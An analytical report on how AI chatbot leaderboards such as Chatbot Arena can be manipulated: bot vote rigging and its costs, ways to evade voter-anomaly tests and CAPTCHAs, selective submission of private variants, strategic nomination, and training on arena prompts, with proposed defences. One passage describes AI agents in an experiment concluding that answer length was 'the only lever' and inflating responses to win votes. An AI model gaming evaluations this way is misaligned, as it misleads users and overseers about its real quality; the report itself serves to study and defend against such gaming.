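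Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what share of real voters are this careless. Random votes are of little use to a manipulator, since they moved one model up and another down by the same amount. When the researchers made 10% of the votes favour the target model instead, all three models rose: Llama-2-13b from 39th to 28th, Mistral-7b from 36th to 29th, and Llama-2-7b from 21st to 17th. Careless voting matters more because it makes false votes harder to detect. A site that removes votes that look wrong will also remove some cast by careless visitors and some by careful visitors with unusual tastes.

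### From prompts to dollars

Huang, Nasr and colleagues turn these counts into money with a formula:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the detector

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number each account may take. These actions may be votes or interactions, depending on which the site limits or charges for. The brackets round up because an attacker can't buy part of an account.

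With no defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the detector is the only significant expense. To estimate its price, the researchers assumed that each prompt would need 50 answers of 512 tokens (word fragments) from each of 30 models. That comes to about $0.13 per closed model, at $5 per million tokens, and about $0.05 per open model, at $1.80 per million. With 10 closed and 20 open models, each prompt costs about $2.20, and 200 prompts cost $440. The researchers stress that Arena has always had some defences, so a real attack would have cost more.

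The next table applies the formula to the 45,000 interactions that took Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated the $440 and $2.20 figures. The account prices, CAPTCHA prices and limits per account are assumptions chosen only to show how the formula behaves.

| Defence | Accounts | Actions | Detector | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | $0 | $440 | $440 |
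| CAPTCHA each time, assumed at $0.002 | $0 | $90 | $440 | $530 |
| 100 interactions per account, accounts assumed at $1 | $450 | $0 | $440 | $890 |
| 20 interactions per account, accounts assumed at $10 | $22,500 | $0 | $440 | $22,940 |
| A new prompt each time, at $2.20 | $0 | $99,000 | included | $99,000 |

The table assumes that software does all the work. If the site's checks forced people to do the work by hand at a minute per interaction, 45,000 interactions would take 750 hours, and wages could easily be the largest cost.

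### What each defence adds

A login requirement raises the cost per account, especially if the site asks for something scarce such as a phone number. Most honest visitors already have an email address or a social media account, so they pay nothing extra. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, which would change the prompts and votes behind the ranking. They measure neither effect.

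Rate limits lower m, the number of actions per account. They work only with logins or some other way to tell visitors apart. A manipulator can get around a rate limit at no account cost if accounts are free, and needs only one account if there is no limit on its actions. In the table, making accounts ten times as expensive and the limit five times as strict raises the total account cost 50-fold.

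A sensible vote limit should do little harm to honest users. The average user in the simulation data cast only 3.5 votes, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting the limit near the number a typical user casts, such as the median. This would restrict heavy users, who may be some of the most useful voters.

The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on whether the site limits votes or prompts. Zhao and colleagues describe Arena's limit in 2024 as a cap on votes per internet address per day. The Gemini attack needed 696 votes but 45,000 prompts, so an attacker would need seven accounts under a limit of 100 votes and 450 under a limit of 100 prompts. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping visitors from looking at many battles without voting. That would make it harder to wait for the target model to appear, but how much it would help is unclear. Huang, Nasr and colleagues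 found that casting ties or random votes in the other battles left the number of interactions about the same. Min and colleagues found that doing so cut the gain from about five places to two, but also that a manipulator who can identify the other models gains more by voting in every battle anyway.

CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software, raise the cost per action, since an attacker can pay a commercial service a fee to solve each one. At the price assumed above, this would add $90 to the attacker's costs, while every honest visitor would have to solve a puzzle for every vote. Arena already used Google's reCAPTCHA and another bot check in October 2024, according to Zhao and colleagues, whose automated queries got past both.

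In theory, requiring new prompts raises the manipulator's cost the most. If the site ignores or gives less weight to votes on prompts it has seen before, the manipulator needs a new prompt and a new classifier for every interaction. At $2.20 per interaction, 45,000 interactions would cost $99,000. Honest users would hardly notice, although their votes on common questions would count for less. Arena was already removing duplicates among the most common 0.1% of prompts in 2024.

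The $99,000 estimate assumes the most expensive kind of detector. The $2.20 pays for 50 answers from each of 30 models, but a classifier for one target trains on only 100 answers, which would cost at most about $0.26 at the same prices and cut the total to about $11,500. A detector that works on any prompt avoids most of the cost. Min and colleagues trained one on 4,000 prompts for each of 25 models, in a few hours on two graphics processors. At Huang, Nasr and colleagues' prices and answer length, the data would cost at most about $260. The detector picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on new prompts. It also correctly identified 161 of 180 answers to new prompts collected from three models on Arena's own site. Cho and Kim's detector also works on new prompts. Requiring unique prompts may still raise costs somewhat, because these detectors make more mistakes than the best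 prompt-specific ones, but $99,000 is no longer a reasonable estimate of the increase.

Tests for unusual voters also lower m, because they limit how much one account can do before the site flags it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues proposed using the existing ranking to calculate how probable each user's votes would be if the user were honest. The site does the same for many simulated honest users and flags anyone whose votes are less probable than 99% of theirs. The test caught manipulators who voted randomly in battles without the target, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles, because their votes looked normal.

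Min and colleagues got similar results. The test detected their main method, but when the manipulator disguised some of the votes, the detection rate fell to about 20% and the gain in rank fell by less than 15%. The version that used only public scores was hard to detect even without disguised votes.

A simpler check did better against the simplest attack, which is to abstain whenever the target model is missing. Min and colleagues suspended users for 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row, and the attack's gain fell by 80%. A manipulator who varies those choices would not trigger the suspension.

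These tests also flag honest users. A test that flags the least probable 1% will flag about one honest user in 100, or nearly 4,800 people if the site ran it once on each of the 477,322 users in the simulation data. The site can't rely on disagreement to find bad voters either, because careful raters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and as much time as they wanted. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

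A site can also filter out suspicious votes without assessing who cast them. When Min and colleagues discarded every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning lost, the gain from their main rigging method fell from about ten places to six. This modest benefit comes with a serious distortion, because deleting only the upsets makes strong models look stronger than they are.

Finally, the site can add random noise to the public scores. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest this so that a manipulator who copies the ranking to look normal also copies its errors. In their simulation, more noise made manipulators easier to detect but moved more models out of their correct places. This defence lowers m in the same way as other tests for unusual voters, but it gives every reader a less accurate ranking. If Arena added noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each score, it would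 publish two models 7 points apart, like the top two in November, in the wrong order about 16% of the time. Sharing the votes would also undermine the defence, since anyone with the full data could recalculate the true scores.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that none of these defences would stop somebody who can hire enough real people to vote. The defences are meant to make rigging expensive, and the researchers calculated most of the cost increase they describe. They measured the effects of only two defences, the tests for unusual voters and the noisy ranking.

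### Evidence from live arenas

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations, because testing a real attack would damage a ranking that other people use. The main exception is a test by Zhao and colleagues in October 2024. Their software submitted 100 prompts to Arena, read the answers and voted for a tie every time to avoid favouring any model. The test therefore showed that software could cast votes on Arena, but not whether those votes could change a model's rank.

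In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues published a note in which Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Their paper cites Zhao and colleagues, whose test cast only ties, so Arena presumably didn't count that test as an attempt. The note is also weak evidence that nobody had tried, because Arena could only know about attempts it had caught or somebody had admitted, and in the simulations, attempts that looked like ordinary voting were the hardest to catch.

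Arena has added defences since Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024 and Min and colleagues did so in September. The published version of Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper lists bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users as already in place, with login and reCAPTCHA "being integrated". *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes Arena as monitoring prompts for signs of coordinated voting. None of the studies tested these defences together on the live site, so it is unclear how well they work.

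None of these studies reports a confirmed case in which false votes changed a public ranking, but there is at least one unconfirmed claim. An anonymous internet user described manipulating Arena to profit from two betting markets. People discussing the claim online put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000, though not all of them were sure the claim was true. That much would cover the cost of the cheaper attacks in the table above several times over, but not the one that needs 2,250 accounts at $10 each.

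## How far can a developer climb by choosing which models to enter?

A developer can raise a model's rank on an arena without any false votes. One way is to test several versions of the model and publish only the best result, which is called selective submission. Another is to enter extra models whose presence raises the target model's rank, which is called strategic nomination. Checks for suspicious voters can't catch either method, because every voter may be honest.

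### The luck in a best score

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of a model whose true score is 1,500. Each copy's measured score differs from 1,500 by chance, with a standard error of 10 points. The best of the ten will score about 1,515 on average, and the best of 27 copies about 1,520. A developer who publishes only the best score gains 15 or 20 points without improving the model.

The expected gain is

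gain = e(N) × standard error

where e(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so each further copy adds less than the one before. More votes also reduce the gain. Against opponents of similar strength, a model's standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of its number of battles. The table shows the expected gain in points.

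| Identical copies tested | 1,200 battles each | 3,000 battles each | 10,000 battles each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 | 8 |

With only 26 points between the first and tenth text models in November 2026, a gain of 15 could be worth several places.

Developers normally test versions that differ, so part of the gain is real. If the versions' true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten will lead the average version by about 22 points after 1,200 battles each. On average, half of that lead is luck and half is a real advantage with Arena's voters. New votes will gradually remove only the half due to luck.

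### Private variants in early 2025

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues tried to count the private variants each company was testing. Arena left these variants out of the data it shared, so the researchers wrote software that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The software asked the hidden models to identify themselves and voted only for ties. When a model consistently named the same company, the researchers attributed it to that company.

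The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it launched its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are estimates, because a model's output can name the wrong maker, and the researchers published the code names so that companies could correct any errors. The three months they studied included the run-up to Meta's launch, so another company might have had the most variants in a different period.

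The researchers suspect that the practice began earlier. A Google Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook it on the 21st. They argue that a company is unlikely to top the table twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that either company benefited from a lucky score.

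They also simulated how much selection could add. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the first result and 27 for the second. Chance contributes only about 10 points at 1,200 battles, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences in quality between the variants. The simulation can't show how large those differences are in practice.

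A live test in March 2025 gave more direct evidence. The researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the AI company Cohere, without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. A developer who published the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

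The researchers then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. But the researchers describe the two scores as "extreme ends", so the gap may overstate the usual difference.

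Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and some had entered Cohere models on Arena before. They disclose this and say the study began after they noticed that one of these models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. They therefore had a stake in the outcome, but entering models also gave them data that most outsiders lacked.

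They first recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. They also wanted a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each company. Their other three recommendations were to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, choose pairings that reduce uncertainty about the ranking, and list every retired model.

Publishing every score would be the most effective remedy for selective submission, because readers could see all 27 results instead of only the best one. Limiting a developer to three models would only reduce the advantage. The best of three identical copies still gains about 8 points at 1,200 battles, and the developer could test three more afterwards unless the limit covered the whole period before a launch.

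### What happened with Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranked model was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had openly labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public release. They soon noticed that the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that Arena's voters had seen.

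The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes the ranked version of Maverick as "optimized for conversationality". It also reports that Maverick's rank confused users because they did not find the model better than those ranked below it.

Arena partly blamed Meta, saying in a statement quoted in Willison (2025) that Meta had not interpreted its rules the way it expects developers to and had not been open enough about tuning this version to please human voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the downloadable version of Maverick to be scored separately, and promised to update its policies. It later confirmed that it had helped Meta with testing before the launch, as it had helped many other companies.

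The main problem with Maverick's score was that it came from an experimental version buyers couldn't get, so it was a poor guide to the model they could use. That version may well have deserved second place with Arena's voters, although selecting from 27 variants may have added some luck to its score. Collecting more votes would not have helped, because they would only have measured the experimental version more precisely.

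### Arena's reply to the paper

In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, LMArena disputed the claim that private testing could add 100 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the researchers drew scores from a bell curve whose spread they chose themselves, without fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The current version of the paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, so the researchers may have changed the simulation.

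LMArena ran a simulation with identical copies, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is fairly close to the 14 points the table above gives for the same case. LMArena called the effect minimal, but 11 points is more than the 7 that separated the top two text models in November 2026.

The company also argued that the gain soon disappears because Arena keeps collecting new votes. How soon depends on whether Arena keeps the old ones. If it keeps the 3,000 votes from before the launch, an 11-point gain falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point only after 30,000. If it discards them, the gain disappears at once. According to its changelog, Arena did this in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5, updating the model's scores on four leaderboards to count only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason.

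LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is fair when the variants really differ. But the best model for Arena's voters may not be the best for other users, and a company that tests 27 versions gets much more of this help than one that tests only one.

LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped, so Arena had not shown that either was better. It also complained that the researchers had left out the intervals, which the current paper includes. LMArena is right about the statistics, but a company that could choose between the two scores would still publish the higher one, and four other models ranked between them.

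LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also denied that its policy was unstated, saying that its rules had been public since March 2024. Those rules, published by LMSYS (2024), the research group that first ran the site, did allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously and withdraw them. But LMArena promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants. The practice was not secret, but a small developer could easily have missed it.

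The two sides also disagreed about how much of the arena's activity involved open models. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of claiming 8.8%, a figure that left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download. The current paper gives 29.7% for these open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones. Together they make 38.6%, so the two sides' figures now nearly match. LMArena also rejected the paper's estimate of the benefit of training on arena data, because it came from a separate benchmark that uses a model as the judge.

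### What Arena allows today

LMArena promised one change aimed at selective submission. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The next version of its policy explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants and committed LMArena to listing retired models publicly from 15 June 2025.

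Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still set no fixed limit on private variants. Arena tests each variant until its score stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it, then shares the result privately with the developer. Only publicly available models can stay on the leaderboard, so the developer decides which variant's score other people see by choosing which one to release.

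After a tested model's release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes. The rule no longer depends on whether the developer tested more than ten variants, but it no longer specifies how many votes are needed. Developers can't stop the test of a model that is already public, and Arena publishes the score when the test ends.

Other rules should make it harder to publish one model's score and release a different model, as happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a public score before its official release must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can be retested. These rules don't stop a developer from choosing the luckiest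 of ten variants and releasing it.

A smaller loophole may have closed during 2026. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, allowed developers to choose a system prompt for a public model, but the current rules no longer include this permission. A system prompt is standing instructions that shape a model's answers, so changing it is one of the cheapest ways to make a new variant.

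Arena has adopted the recommendation to list retired models, but not those to limit private variants and publish all their scores. A reader of the leaderboard still can't tell whether a new model's score is the only one its developer obtained or the best of 30.

### Adding a model to help another

Strategic nomination also depends on extra entries, but none of them has to score well. Fleisig and colleagues explain it with the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Suppose 48 voters prefer A to B and 52 prefer B to A, so B wins by 52 points to 48. A's supporters then nominate C, whom they rank between A and B and whom B's supporters rank last.

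The 48 voters now rank the candidates A, C, B, so each gives A two points and B none. The other 52 rank them B, A, C, so each gives B two points and A one. A's total is 48 × 2 + 52 = 148 and B's is 52 × 2 = 104. A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

A developer can help its model pass a rival on an arena by entering another model that usually loses to the developer's model but beats the rival. Fleisig and colleagues looked for the best model to add for each of the 55 models in a set of about 100,000 Arena votes. They added up to ten copies of that model, along with copies of its battles, and recalculated the ranking. Most gains were between one and seven places, but the largest was 15, with one model rising from 19th to fourth. Finding the best model to copy for all 55 models took less than five minutes of computing, as did finding the best language to prompt in for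 a related attack.

These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect on a live site. The average model in this dataset took part in about 3,600 battles, so ten copies would add about 36,000, equal to a third of the original data. The copies also repeat every recorded result exactly, so if A was lucky against C, the simulation repeats that luck ten times, whereas real voters would judge each new copy afresh. If voters followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, adding C would not change the gap between A and B except by chance. The attack needs some matchups that Bradley–Terry doesn't describe well, or a small, noisy set of votes.

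Another obstacle is that Arena currently accepts only "first-party" models, so a developer could not enter ten copies of a competitor's model. It could still enter weak models of its own, if it knew which ones would hurt its rivals more than they hurt its best model.

### Giving less weight to weak models

One simple defence is to stop anyone from entering many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a different way of counting. In a standard Borda count with n candidates, the candidate in place r gets n − r points. In the harmonic version, it gets 1/r points, so the order of candidates near the bottom matters much less. Kiribati has used the standard version and Nauru the harmonic one. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic nomination in both countries, with much less effect in Nauru.

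To apply the idea to an arena, they first rank models by their head-to-head results. They then multiply the wins of the model in place r by

weight = (1 − β) + β/r

and fit the usual Bradley–Terry model. When β is 0, every win counts equally. They judged that 0.75 gave the best balance between preventing large gains and preserving the original ranking. At that setting, a win by the first model counts as 1, a win by the tenth as 0.325 and a win by the fiftieth as 0.265.

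The harmonic version cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The harmonic version therefore helps against the largest attacks but not against ordinary ones, which may be all a developer in second place needs to reach first. It also changes the ranking for everyone, because wins by lower-ranked models count for less even when nobody is cheating.

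### Copies entered in the open

A developer can benefit from extra entries even if every score is public. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who enter several copies of the same model and care only about the best rank any copy gets. The paper assumes that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is the most favourable case for Arena's method.

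Entering a copy of a model gives the developer another chance at a lucky score, because the copy gets its own set of votes. The copy also becomes a new opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the original. The researchers proved that the extra chance outweighs the effect of the new opponent when there are enough models and votes, provided that the model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a leaderboard its developer cares about. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

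Hays and colleagues estimated the effect on Arena by treating the published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones and simulating new votes. They added between one and five copies of each model in turn. A single copy raised some models by about eight places on average on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair. Models in a tight cluster gained most, while those at the very top and bottom gained little.

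A proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models when it enters them. The site calculates scores as usual, then lowers any model's score that is above the score of a model its developer ranked higher. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1,500 and copy 2 scores 1,520, the site lowers copy 2 to 1,500. If the scores are the other way round, they stay as they are. Either way, the developer's best score is copy 1's, so entering the second copy gives the developer no extra chance of a higher score.

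You-Rank-We-Rank works even if the site doesn't know which models are copies, which matters because a developer could disguise copies with small changes. In the simulations, copying gained almost nothing on average under this method, although a few models still rose by up to about two places. The ranking also became more accurate, often with dozens fewer pairs of models in the wrong order, because developers supplied correct information about their own models. It was still more accurate when developers made moderate mistakes.

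But developers may have reasons to give a false order. Suppose a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and only the open one has a chance of leading its category. If the company ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model will pull the open one down too. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard, which removes this incentive but can put the same two models in a different order on different leaderboards. Another version of the rule ignores the developer's order when the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, so that a false order can't override clear evidence.

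A bigger difficulty is that the proof assumes all models arrive together, but Arena adds new ones almost every day. A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, and then enter another copy, ranking it above the first, and repeat this until one did well. Arena could perhaps prevent this by fixing each developer's order in advance, but developers don't know how good their future models will be.

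Hays and colleagues do not object to private testing. They suggest it could help developers rank their own models correctly, as long as the public score uses only new votes. A company could then test 50 variants to learn which was best, but lucky results in those tests would not raise its public score. Counting only new votes may be more practical than limiting the number of private variants, since Arena already collects new votes after each release.

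### When a model leaves

Removing a model can also change the order of the others. Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched each of their datasets for the model whose removal would change the ranking most, then deleted it and all its battles. On Arena-55k, this moved 28 other models, one of them by ten places, and made five changes to which models were in the top ten.

The results varied considerably between datasets. Removing the most influential team from the basketball data moved 27 others by up to 13 places, although that team played in only 0.5% of the games. On Vision Arena, two models moved by up to two places. On MT-Bench, no other model moved, even though the deleted model took part in nearly a third of the comparisons. The number of connections a model had to others was the most consistent predictor of its influence.

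Part of such a change may come from having fewer votes. Fleisig and colleagues checked this by comparing the effect of removing a model with that of removing the same number of battles at random. For 38% of models, adding or removing one other model changed their rank by more than the random deletions did. In the study's larger dataset, the presence of a whole family of models, such as Anthropic's Claude, moved other models by at most four places.

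Arena normally retires a model by no longer choosing it for battles, which is less drastic than deleting its old votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, while its code listed only 47 as retired. The retirement rate was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for fully open-source ones.

Retiring a model can distort a ranking if users' requests change over time. The researchers simulated four models on two kinds of task, with most early battles on the first and most later ones on the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When D retired halfway through, its score never reflected its strength on the second task, and the order of the models changed. In another simulation, groups of models rarely met one another, and the fitted ranking put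 four of the seven models in the wrong order. The researchers chose the win rates and pairings themselves, so the simulations show how retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how often this has happened on Arena.

A developer has only limited control over removals. It can withdraw its own model, and under current rules Arena will remove a new model if the developer ends access within 30 days. It can't make Arena retire a competitor's model, although releasing a cheaper and better one may eventually lead Arena to do so.

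### What an extra entry costs

Arena's rules mention no fee for testing an unreleased model, but the company also sells evaluations to laboratories, and those prices aren't public. Outsiders can estimate only the costs of making a variant and answering users' prompts. An identical copy costs nothing to make, and different versions may cost little extra because companies usually have several candidates left when they finish developing a model.

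Cohere's records show that it received 567,319 requests from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025 for five public models and three private variants, or about 71,000 per model. If each answer was 512 tokens long and tokens cost $5 per million, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed for vote rigging, answering the requests would have cost roughly $180 per model.

Ten copies with 1,200 votes each would need 12,000 answers, which would cost about $31. Not every answer leads to a vote, so if a developer had to supply ten answers for each vote, the total would be about $310, for an expected gain of 15 points. Newer models that reason at length could cost far more. At 10,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, the same 120,000 answers would cost $30,000. These illustrative prices leave out the cost of processing prompts and keeping servers available. Still, $30,000 is a small sum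 for a company that can train a leading model.

Arena's users also do some of the work of testing private variants. Under today's rules, every battle must include at least one public model, so two private variants can't share a battle. Testing 27 variants with 3,000 votes each would therefore take 81,000 battles, almost as many as in the entire dataset that Fleisig and colleagues studied. The developer gets those votes free, along with prompts it may be able to use for training.

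## How much does targeting an arena's prompts move a rank?

A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. It can train the model on these prompts to get better at what visitors ask and to answer in the way they like. Voters can also help a model by choosing prompts that suit it and then voting honestly. Both are forms of query-targeted optimisation, and neither involves false votes. Learning from real users' questions is also a normal way to improve a model, so what should count as manipulation is less clear here than with vote rigging.

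### Training on visitors' prompts

To test how much this kind of training could help, *The Leaderboard Illusion* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own mix of instruction-following, multilingual, maths and coding data. Each run used about 166,000 examples.

They tested the three models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 English prompts that Arena's team selected from visitors' harder questions. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The points in the table come from applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the win rates.

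| Examples from Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | Equivalent gain | MMLU accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | – | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 154 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 204 points | 65.9% |

The paper's figure of "up to 112%" is a relative gain, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or about 26 percentage points. Most of the gain came with the first 30% of arena data, and none of it carried over to MMLU.

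At an assumed 1,000 tokens per example, each training run would take very roughly five to ten hours on one modern graphics processor and cost less than $50 at $3 an hour. A larger model would cost more.

Arena replied that the experiment was not evidence about its leaderboard, because it used a fixed set of 500 prompts and no human votes. The researchers had chosen Arena-Hard because its rankings have a reported correlation of 98.6% with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models well and still overstate the progress of a model trained on very similar prompts. Judge models also rate answers differently from voters. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven judge models with Chatbot Arena's voters and found significant differences in how they responded to length and bold text. Arena is therefore right that the 204 points do not estimate what the model would have gained on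 its site, though a true gain of zero would be surprising.

The flat MMLU score also doesn't show that the improvement was useful only on Arena, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how well a model converses. Without a fourth model trained on chat prompts from another site, we can't tell how much of the gain came from Arena's prompts in particular and how much came from real conversations in general.

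### A test with human voters

An experiment from October 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used a small number of human votes. Ten AI agents each got the same 30-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia and up to six days to turn it into an assistant. Visitors then compared the assistants in an arena built for the experiment. Each agent received the questions, both answers and the votes from its own model's 213 to 276 battles, and had three more days to improve the model.

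In a second arena, eight of the ten models narrowed their gap to Nvidia's assistant. The median style-adjusted gain across all ten was 28 points. On standard benchmarks, the median model closed only another 2% of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's assistant. The models that gained most with voters differed from those that gained most on benchmarks.

The agents used an average of 288 GPU-hours and $54 of API credit per model in this second stage. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the total is a little over $900 per model.

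This doesn't establish what it takes to shift a score by 28 points. The average model's score was based on only about 145 battles in the first arena and 200 in the second, so each score had a standard error of roughly 25 to 30 points. All ten gaps were also measured against the same model, Nvidia's assistant, so an unluckily low second score for it would have narrowed every gap. The agents had extra training time as well as the votes, and no control group received only the extra time.

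### Who gets the prompts

A large sample of old prompts is useful partly because prompts recur. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, though some of these may be single battles that Cohere logged twice because both models were its own. Repeats between months matter more to a developer, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January.

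Memorising those prompts would have limited benefit, since Arena was already removing duplicates among the most common ones. Learning what kinds of questions visitors ask may help more. In a released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. What visitors ask also changes over time, which makes recent data more valuable. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

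Developers received very different amounts of this data. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the prompts Arena sent out and Google 19.2%, or well over a million each. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories including Stanford, Princeton and Allen AI. A company gets more prompts if it enters more models, if Arena shows those models more often, and if the company hosts them itself. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

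On a single day, one provider's models could appear in a much larger share of battles than another's. On 31 January 2025, one unreleased model that identified itself as Google's appeared in 52 of the 152 battles the researchers collected, or 34%. The highest daily rate they saw for Reka was 3.3%.

Arena says it shows the best models more often because this gives visitors a better experience. That is reasonable for a website, but it also gives companies already at the top the most data that could help them stay there. The researchers think companies probably use this data, either to train models or to decide what other data to collect, but they have no direct evidence. If all the leading companies do use it, their gains may largely cancel out in the ranking, and developers with little access to the data would lose the most.

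*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all the data so that every developer could use it. The votes that LMArena promised to share would not be enough for this. About 90% of the public battles collected for *The Leaderboard Illusion* came without the prompts or answers, so developers could use them to check the ranking but not to train a model.

### Longer answers and style control

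A developer can learn from little data that voters tend to prefer longer answers. In the first round of Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was slightly longer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. One agent concluded from its battles that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer responses. The model that gained most between the two rounds increased its median answer from 61 tokens to 508, and its gap to Nvidia's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35.

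Arena adjusts for this with a method called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how they added style to the Bradley–Terry model in August 2024. For length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γz))

where a and b are the models' strengths, as before. To get z, Arena divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length and then standardises the result. This makes 40 tokens against 20 a large difference and 520 against 500 a small one. The computer estimates γ, the effect of length on votes, at the same time as the strengths. If A wins only as often as its longer answers would predict, its strength doesn't rise. Arena handles headers, bold text and lists in the same way.

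Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's published value for γ was 0.249, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% better odds of winning. That equals about 43 points, more than the gap between the first and tenth text models in November 2026. Each formatting feature added only three to five points. When Arena applied style control in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Style control has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues.

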